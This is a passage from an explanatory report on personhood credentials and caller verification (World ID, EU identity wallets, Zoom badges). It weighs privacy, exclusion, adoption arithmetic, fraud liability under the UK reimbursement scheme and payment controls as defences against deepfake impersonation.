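If a gift of cryptocurrency can invalidate consent, pressure from an employer might too. An employee may not feel free to refuse a scan if her boss has an Orb in the office and wants a badge on her video calls. World says no personal data leave the phone during a Deep Face check. According to The Next Web, critics reply that collecting the scans creates its own risks, particularly when recruitment has disproportionately targeted lower-income communities.

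### What people say and what they share

In October 2024 Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*. Participants trusted governments most to issue the credentials, followed by non-profit organisations. Some preferred private companies for social media, and one of them feared that a government credential on those platforms would add another layer of surveillance.

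The interview participants disagreed about biometrics. One man would give a fingerprint but not a face scan, because street cameras could then track him. Another trusted the iris most because he thought it was the hardest to copy. A woman who had heard of World ID preferred email because she knew what data the provider kept. The interviews show reasons for concern but not how common they are, because about two-thirds of the participants had a background in technology and 87% had a degree.

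*Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2026) tested what people might disclose from the EU's identity wallets, which are due by the end of 2026. The 1,002 participants who gave valid responses each accepted or rejected 20 simulated requests from websites. Without help, they made mistakes about 15% of the time, such as sharing a document that the site had no good reason to request. Showing them experts' recommendations reduced this to about 7%.

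If 10 million users each faced one such request, a 7% error rate would still mean 700,000 mistakes. (The paper says 70,000, which is a slip.)

In a separate survey of 1,035 people, about 20% said they would give a news site their official ID. But people shared more when shown a request. Almost nobody in the survey would have shared medical records with LinkedIn, whereas about 31% of the unaided participants in the study accepted a request to do so. Participants may have been careless because no real data were at stake, but a real website could pressure people to share by refusing service.

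Websites will have to register the data they want, and the wallet will block requests for anything else. Zingg and colleagues doubt that anyone can check whether hundreds of thousands of websites need all the data they register. Oversharing could also make later calls less safe, because criminals could use the data to carry out a SIM swap or pass a bank's identity questions over the phone.

### People who cannot or will not enrol

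Each way of enrolling shuts out different people. Requiring government documents excludes people who have none. World had about 1,500 active Orbs across 160 countries in April 2026, or about nine per country on average. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees said travelling to an Orb was impractical. Another interviewee said construction work had worn down his father's fingerprints. A reviewer of BrightID, an app in which users vouch for each other, complained that it was hard to find people to connect with.

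Other people will refuse on principle. One participant in Zingg and colleagues' research wrote that they would never get a digital ID because the EU could use it to track them. EU law makes its digital ID wallet voluntary and requires other ways to identify oneself to stay available. But people have little choice if the wallet takes a minute and the alternative takes a week.

### Anonymous proof or a passport

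Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials could prevent a greater loss of privacy. If AI-driven deception overwhelms online services, those services may demand legal identification, which could connect people's names to everything they do online. The paper cites a Chinese government proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities. The FCC's proposal to collect government ID numbers from ordinary phone customers is a milder example.

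An anonymous credential can replace demands for ID only if the service doesn't want the user's name. A bank needs the name, and a shop that profits from knowing its customers has little reason to accept an anonymous credential instead. The wallet study suggests that many people would hand over their ID if the shop asked.

The opposing argument is that checks become routine when people can prove they are human without revealing much about themselves. A newspaper would not demand passports on its tip line, because most sources would hang up. It might ask for anonymous proof that a caller is human if doing so drove away only one caller in twenty and stopped thousands of AI-generated calls. But that one caller could be the whistleblower with the most to lose. She can't inspect the cryptography, her voice may identify her anyway, and a flaw discovered years later could expose who was behind her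 pseudonym.

The case for credentials is therefore strong where a service already demands identification or soon would, and weak where people can now call without proving anything. Adler and colleagues recommend that governments decide which services should accept a personhood credential in place of ID. Governments should also protect some lines, such as tip lines and helplines, from any requirement to prove personhood. Those lines would get more AI calls, but a newspaper has to check a tip whether it comes from a person or an AI.

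### Which safeguards help

| Harm | Useful safeguards | What they leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Ask for a name only when the task needs it, and allow text or a disguised voice | The carrier still knows the number |
| Tracking | Use a different pseudonym or token for each recipient, and check revocation lists locally | Recordings still contain faces and voices |
| Loss of biometric data | Compare faces on the holder's device, delete scans and offer enrolment without biometrics | A biometric check for duplicates still needs stored data |
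| Exposure of contacts | Delete call records quickly, and don't rely only on vouching | The platform still has to connect the call |
| Exclusion | Offer several ways to enrol and a usable route for people who don't | The other route may be slower |

Some protections against fraud reduce privacy. To stop people from lending or selling credentials, several of Ide and Sharma's interviewees suggested repeated face or fingerprint checks, and one wanted to block use from unfamiliar locations. Another proposed a video call during enrolment in which the applicant would show the whole room to prove that nobody was controlling her. Such checks may be reasonable before a HK$200 million transfer, but not before a call to ask whether a clinic treats addiction.

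## Why adoption is slow

Privacy worries keep some people from enrolling in verification systems. Even willing users gain little, though, from a proof that few others can give or check. If a share *p* of people can prove a claim, and people enrol independently of one another, everyone in a meeting of *n* can prove it with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Share who can prove the claim | Two-person call | Five-person meeting |
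|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

World ID's adoption is well below the level in the first row. Only about 1.1 million of its 17.9 million users were in North America, according to figures Axios cited in April 2026. That is about 0.3% of the population of the US and Canada, so the chance that two random people there both have a World ID is less than 1 in 100,000.

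In practice, people don't enrol independently. Suppose the 30% consists of everyone at three in ten equal-sized companies and nobody at the rest. Then every participant can be verified in 30% of internal meetings, instead of 0.2%. Verification is also easier in calls where only one side has to prove something. In the clinic call, the chance is *p*, provided the clinic has software to check the proof.

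### When a missing proof means something

Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent and fraudsters never verify. If *f* is the share of calls that are fraudulent and *v* the share of honest callers who verify, then:

P(fraud | no proof) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *v*))

| Honest callers who verify | Chance that an unverified call is fraudulent | Honest calls lost per 100,000 if proof is compulsory |
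|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 89,910 |
| 90% | 1% | 9,990 |
| 99% | 9% | 999 |

Proof systems provide most of their benefit only once nearly everyone uses them. Raising adoption from 10% to 90% of honest callers takes an enormous effort, yet even then a missing proof is only weak evidence that a caller is dishonest. If there is one dishonest caller for every 1,000 honest ones, and dishonest callers can't obtain a proof, ten out of eleven unverified callers are still honest at 99% adoption.

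Some services refuse unverified users anyway. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World argues that websites may block AI agents that can't show there is a person behind them. It gives the example of Amazon, which blocked an agent called Muse shortly after its launch. World, which sells a way round such blocks, says they inconvenience users and may cost the websites money.

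A company can reach high coverage among its own staff much sooner, and it can apply the rule only to risky requests. Suppose again that one in ten unexpected calls in which a "chief financial officer" demands a secret transfer is fake. If 90% of genuine executives verify, an unverified one has a 53% chance of being fake. If 99% verify, the chance rises to 92%. A bank could get similar results by enrolling the staff who phone its customers, as long as customers knew to expect the proof.

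This works less well if fraudsters can verify too. If half of them could, the 9% in the table would fall to about 5%, and those who verified would have a proof that made them more convincing. About half of US phone calls arrive unsigned, and many fraudulent calls have valid signatures. A fraudster can also pose as someone outside the group, like the fake lawyer in the Italian bank fraud.

### Getting a proof and keeping it

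World released its app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "Proof of Human" credential still requires a visit to an Orb. Users who skip the visit can get a weaker proof from a quick phone check, or use a government document to prove details such as their age, EconoTimes reports. In early 2026, World had nearly 40 million app users, but only a little over 17 million were verified, according to Biometric Update.

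Access to Orbs is uneven. In April, World planned to put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within five to ten minutes of an Orb, and to bring Orbs to people on request in San Francisco, as it had in a pilot in Argentina. These plans don't help people in small towns. If each of the roughly 1,500 Orbs then active enrolled 100 new people a day, enrolling a billion people would take about 18 years.

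Losing a phone can mean losing the credentials stored on it. ForkLog reports that World's April upgrade lets users hold several keys, replace old ones and recover access. A user with a second key on a tablet, for example, could cancel the key on a lost phone. Someone with only one device needs another way to recover access, and if that method is easy, a thief can use it too.

Lost phones also limit how much anyone can conclude from a missing proof. If 5% of a company's 10,000 employees lose or break a phone each year, about two will do so every working day, and they will sound just like a fraudster who claims to have lost his phone.

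### Standards that don't work together

Competing systems make the network problem worse. Suppose 30% of people have enrolled, split equally among three incompatible systems. The chance that both people on a call use the same system is then 3%, compared with 9% if everyone enrolled had used a single system. For all five people in a meeting, the chance falls from 0.2% to 0.003%.

Systems for identifying AI agents are already diverging in this way. Otsuka and colleagues found that products use incompatible credential formats, delegation rules and trust roots (the organisations whose signatures a checker accepts as a starting point). They also found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from when it is issued to when it is withdrawn. Each standard they reviewed lacks something the clinic would need. The EU's wallet framework is designed for citizens, and SAML, a common standard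 for company logins, is designed for people using a browser.

A meeting service can reduce the problem by accepting several verification systems. The Next Web reports that Zoom offers World ID as one option among several. But participants then have to learn what each badge means.

### Delays and misread badges

Zoom calls the World ID check "quick" but doesn't say how long it takes. A meeting with a compulsory check can't start until everyone has passed. If each participant has a 5% chance of needing a second attempt, someone will need one in about 40% of ten-person meetings. The actual failure rate may be higher than 5%. Ide and Sharma cite research in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, though a selfie should be easier. Letting the badge last for a day or a month avoids most of the delay, but gives someone else more time to use the account.

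Nobody appears to have published a study of how people interpret the "Verified Human" badge, but press coverage suggests that they will misread it. UC Today's *Zoom, Tools for Humanity Partner to Tackle AI Impersonation and Deep Fakes* (2026) says telehealth providers could use the technology to check that doctors and patients are who they claim to be, although the badge doesn't confirm a name. The article also says workers will come to look for the badge as they learned to look for the padlock in a web browser. People often take the padlock to mean that a site is honest, when it means that the connection is encrypted, so companies should worry that people will misread the badge in a similar way.

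Differences in the level of proof add to the confusion. Axios reports that World ID offers checks based on a selfie, an official document or an iris scan, and that each company decides which to require. Two services could therefore both call a user "verified" after very different checks.

### Who pays for the check

Those who would have to verify themselves or block fraud are often not the ones who lose money to it. A supplier who enrols in a verification system protects her customer from impostors, and a phone company that blocks a fraudulent call loses the revenue from it. In the Arup fraud, the money was lost by Arup, not by its meeting service or email provider.

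Even a company that bears the whole loss may have good reason to enrol only a few employees. The Next Web puts the average loss from a deepfake fraud against a company at more than $500,000. If a company has a 1% chance of such a loss each year, its expected annual loss is about $5,000. If enrolment takes an hour of each employee's time, at $50 an hour, enrolling 5,000 employees would cost $250,000, while enrolling only the 50 who can approve payments would cost $2,500. Compare the Cloud expects companies to start with small, stable groups such as finance teams (*Zoom adds Tools for Humanity's World ID to verify real human participants*).

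### Company mandates

An employer can require everyone in a group to enrol, which solves the network problem inside that group. Bain Capital and VanEck are doing this with World ID, and they have Orbs in the office so employees don't have to travel to enrol. Nusca notes that companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls.

Few organizations have committed so far. Torpey reports that World presented its Zoom product as part of a set of tools for banks but named no bank as a customer. According to The Next Web, a Wall Street trading desk might accept the regulatory risk for a $100 million deal, while a European public body almost certainly would not. A company's mandate also covers only its own staff, and the company has little power to make a customer or job applicant scan their irises.

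### Making banks pay

Governments can instead shift the cost of fraud to companies that can prevent it. The UK has done this for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Banks used to follow a voluntary code, and the best and worst reimbursement rates among the 14 largest banking groups were 61 percentage points apart, according to Payment Expert (2026).

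Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. The rule covers only individuals, small businesses and small charities that use Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, and it limits reimbursement to £85,000 per claim, so it would not have helped Arup.

The regulator commissioned an outside evaluation of the reimbursement policy's first year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and that the share of losses reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports about 35,000 fewer scams.

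The 65% includes losses that the rule doesn't cover. For claims it does cover, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their money, or £173 million, in the year to September 2025. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

There is little sign that compulsory reimbursement makes customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the evaluation found no significant effect on customers' caution.

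The rule probably contributed to the fall in losses. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) concludes that the rule was a significant reason for firms to strengthen their controls, but not the only one. The firms with the most fraud improved the most, which is consistent with the cost motivating them, but unusually bad results also tend to improve on their own.

The Payment Systems Regulator's reimbursement scheme doesn't require anyone to verify callers, and the phone companies and online platforms that fraudsters use to reach victims pay nothing under it. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* calls on both to do their part, and promises data by the end of 2026 on which platforms the fraudsters use. If phone companies had to pay a share of reimbursements, they would have a stronger reason to check their customers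 before signing calls, but they might also block more honest customers.

### Wallets and defaults

Government wallets could reach more people than Orbs because they build on documents that many people already have. The World Bank's *Global Dataset* counts at least 132 countries whose ID systems support some kind of digital check for in-person services. Using the same ID on a call also requires a calling app that can request the proof and a recipient who accepts that country's credentials. People may be unwilling to show a government ID to a stranger on the phone.

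Phone and app makers can extend verification to more people without asking users to do anything. For example, few people compare encryption keys by hand, but WhatsApp and iMessage now check them automatically. A phone maker could similarly have its calling app exchange keys with saved contacts and warn the user when a contact's key changes.

Defaults work best for proofs that a device can make by itself. They can't supply an employer's statement that someone may approve payments, or an issuer's check that a person has enrolled only once. A phone maker also has a commercial reason to make its system work best with its own phones.

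| Route | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Company mandate | Covers nearly everyone in a small group | Calls with outsiders |
| Liability for fraud | Gives firms a reason to prevent losses | Harm outside the scheme, and firms that don't have to pay |
| Government wallet | Uses documents people already have | Foreign callers, AI agents and people who refuse |
| Default in a phone or app | Needs no effort from users | Claims that require an outside issuer |

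Company mandates and defaults seem most likely to produce results soon, because neither depends on the public enrolling. Liability rules take longer to pass, but they are the only one of the four approaches with measured results against fraud.

### Protecting the payment instead

A company can avoid the network problem by focusing on securing its payments rather than its calls. If every large transfer needs a second approver and a call-back to a saved number, perfectly impersonating the finance chief is not enough to get the money. The rule is useful from the first day because suppliers and customers don't have to enrol in anything.

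Banks can add checks of their own. Frontier Economics lists two UK measures separate from reimbursement. Confirmation of Payee compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and legislation on delayed payments lets banks hold suspicious transfers while they investigate. The 21% fall in losses happened without a general system for verifying callers, which suggests that payment controls can reduce losses substantially on their own.

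These bank checks also fail to stop a lot of fraud. If £73 million was 21% of the earlier losses, about £275 million a year remained. A victim who believes in a false investment will confirm the payment as often as her bank asks, and the name check will pass if the fraudster gives her the real name on the account. Holding payments also delays legitimate ones, such as a deposit due today.

Many harmful calls don't involve a payment. The caller may want a new login from a help desk or a patient's records from a clinic. A bank can hold a transfer for a day, but a receptionist can't take back a test result she has read out, so she still has to check who is calling before she answers.
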